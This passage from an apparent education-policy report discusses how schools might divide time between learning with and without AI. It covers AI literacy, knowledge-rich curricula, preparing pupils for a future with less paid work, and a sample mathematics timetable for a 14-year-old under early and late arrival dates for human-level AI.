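The OECD recommends that pupils develop independent thinking and basic skills first without generative AI, then with tools designed for education, and only then with general-purpose tools. This order is hard to combine with giving AI a third of the timetable at every age. If AI took up 10% of the time in six years of primary school, it would need about 61% in the next five years to average a third over all 11. A ministry that follows the OECD's order will probably give AI a much smaller share overall.

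AI literacy usually means knowing how AI works, how to use it and when not to trust it. The OECD and the European Commission have developed a framework to help countries teach it. According to the OECD, most countries spread AI literacy across several subjects. The Flemish part of Belgium includes writing prompts and judging digital sources in its attainment targets, while Lithuania covers AI in upper secondary computing.

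Supporters of a knowledge-rich curriculum would say that AI literacy isn't enough. They want each subject to teach a planned sequence of facts and ideas, including facts that any chatbot could supply, because people read and reason better about things they already know something about. A pupil who knows that chatbots make things up still can't spot a false claim about the French Revolution unless she knows some history.

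A ministry can't use the argument to choose which facts to teach, and advocates of every subject can use it to ask for more time. Participants in the science workshop leaned the other way, and one said that which science pupils learn may matter less than how they learn it. The two views differ less in the classroom, because pupils who start from the problem of traffic noise still have to learn that sound is a vibration before they can explain why a wall blocks some of it. The remaining disagreement is about how many such facts to teach, and whether to teach them before or after raising the question.

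### If paid work shrinks

All these proposals assume that pupils will have jobs to prepare for. Susskind describes two ways technology could put people out of work. In the first, jobs exist but people can't or won't take them, because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place or feel that the work isn't for people like them. Education mainly helps with skills. In the second, there isn't enough paid work. Better training can't solve that, because it doesn't create jobs. Susskind thinks that the first is the main problem for now, but that governments should take the second seriously later this century.

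In that future the state would have to share out more of the income, and people would need other ways to contribute and to find a purpose. Susskind doubts that education can do much about this if its job is to prepare people for work. But schools have always also taught children to get on with people they didn't choose, and introduced them to music, sport and books. If paid work shrank, schools could spend more time on these things and on teaching students how to argue about public decisions, a skill that would matter more once people's incomes depended on those decisions.

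A ministry that made this change too early would harm poorer pupils most. If schools dropped job preparation in 2030 but most adults still needed jobs in 2060, only richer families could pay for the missing lessons. The experts at the science workshop also warned that people who think of science as a liberal art may treat it as less important than subjects with an obvious economic use.

Many civic, social and personal aims don't need a forecast to justify them. A school choir is worth having whether its members become accountants or live on a basic income. For now, the most useful thing a ministry can do for these aims is protect time for them from exam preparation, which it can do without predicting when paid work will shrink. Social skills also have a practical use. Susskind told CNN that the most valuable jobs will be those where people care who does the work as well as how well it is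 done, and gave the example of holding the hand of someone who is dying.

### Mathematics under an early and a late date

AI can already do mathematics far beyond anything schools teach. As an April Fools' joke in 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that a chatbot had solved a research problem for him. In May 2026, as Susskind recounts, Gowers advised mathematicians to sit down before reading that an OpenAI model had solved a famous problem in geometry. The answer to the OECD's first question is therefore much the same whether human-level AI arrives early or late. The date mainly affects how long the practical reasons for learning mathematics will last.

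The table divides four hours of mathematics a week for a 14-year-old. As in the ministry's example, "early" means by the end of 2030 and "late" means after 2050. The minutes are invented, and a mathematics department would have to debate them.

| Part of the subject | Can AI do it? | Main reason to teach it | Minutes if early | Minutes if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and estimation | Yes, and calculators could long before | Cognitive, as the rest of the subject builds on it | 50 | 50 |
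| Standard methods in algebra and geometry | Yes | Practical, for later courses and technical jobs | 50 | 80 |
| Unfamiliar problems and proof | Yes, at school level and often far beyond | Intrinsic and cognitive | 60 | 40 |
| Data and probability | Yes, though people choose what to ask | Practical, for judging claims and risks | 50 | 40 |
| Using AI and checking its answers | A new need for pupils | Practical | 30 | 30 |
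| **Total** | | | **240** | **240** |

If AI doesn't match human thinking for decades, people will still run engineering projects and design medical trials in the meantime. They can leave most of the calculation to AI, but they have to understand the mathematics well enough to direct the work, so pupils would spend more time on standard methods. If AI matches human thinking early, that reason for learning standard methods could disappear soon after a pupil who is now 14 turns 18. She would still have a reason to learn how to tackle unfamiliar problems, because it trains her to think and some people love it. She would also need probability to vote sensibly or weigh up medical treatment.

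The two timetables have 210 minutes in common (the sum of the smaller figure in each row), so only half an hour a week depends on the date. A department with different values would get a different figure, but could use the same method to find out how much it can settle now. Pupils could also use AI for 50 minutes of the work on data and unfamiliar problems, which would bring them to Susskind's third.

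A loan question shows what pupils could do with and without AI. Suppose someone borrows £5,000 at 6% a year and repays nothing for ten years. Without help, a pupil can work out that the interest is at least £300 a year, so the debt will pass £8,000. If she has learned that money at 6% takes about 12 years to double, she also knows the debt will stay below £10,000. The exact answer is £8,954. If an AI told her £5,895, perhaps because someone had typed the wrong rate, she would know at once that the answer was wrong. With AI, she could compare 50 loans, including some with changing rates and penalties, and explain which she would choose.

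Pupils will take work with AI and work without it seriously only if exams cover both. England's mathematics GCSE already has one paper without a calculator and two with. A paper with AI would be harder to design, because the AI could answer every question, so examiners would have to mark what the pupil asked it and which answers she rejected. The OECD describes a university programming course whose teachers instead questioned students aloud about the code they had handed in and moved the mid-term exam to paper. Students with and without AI then learned about equally well. In a national exam, questioning each of 600,000 pupils for ten minutes would take examiners 100,000 hours, so most of the questioning would have to happen in ordinary lessons, with the pupils' own teachers.
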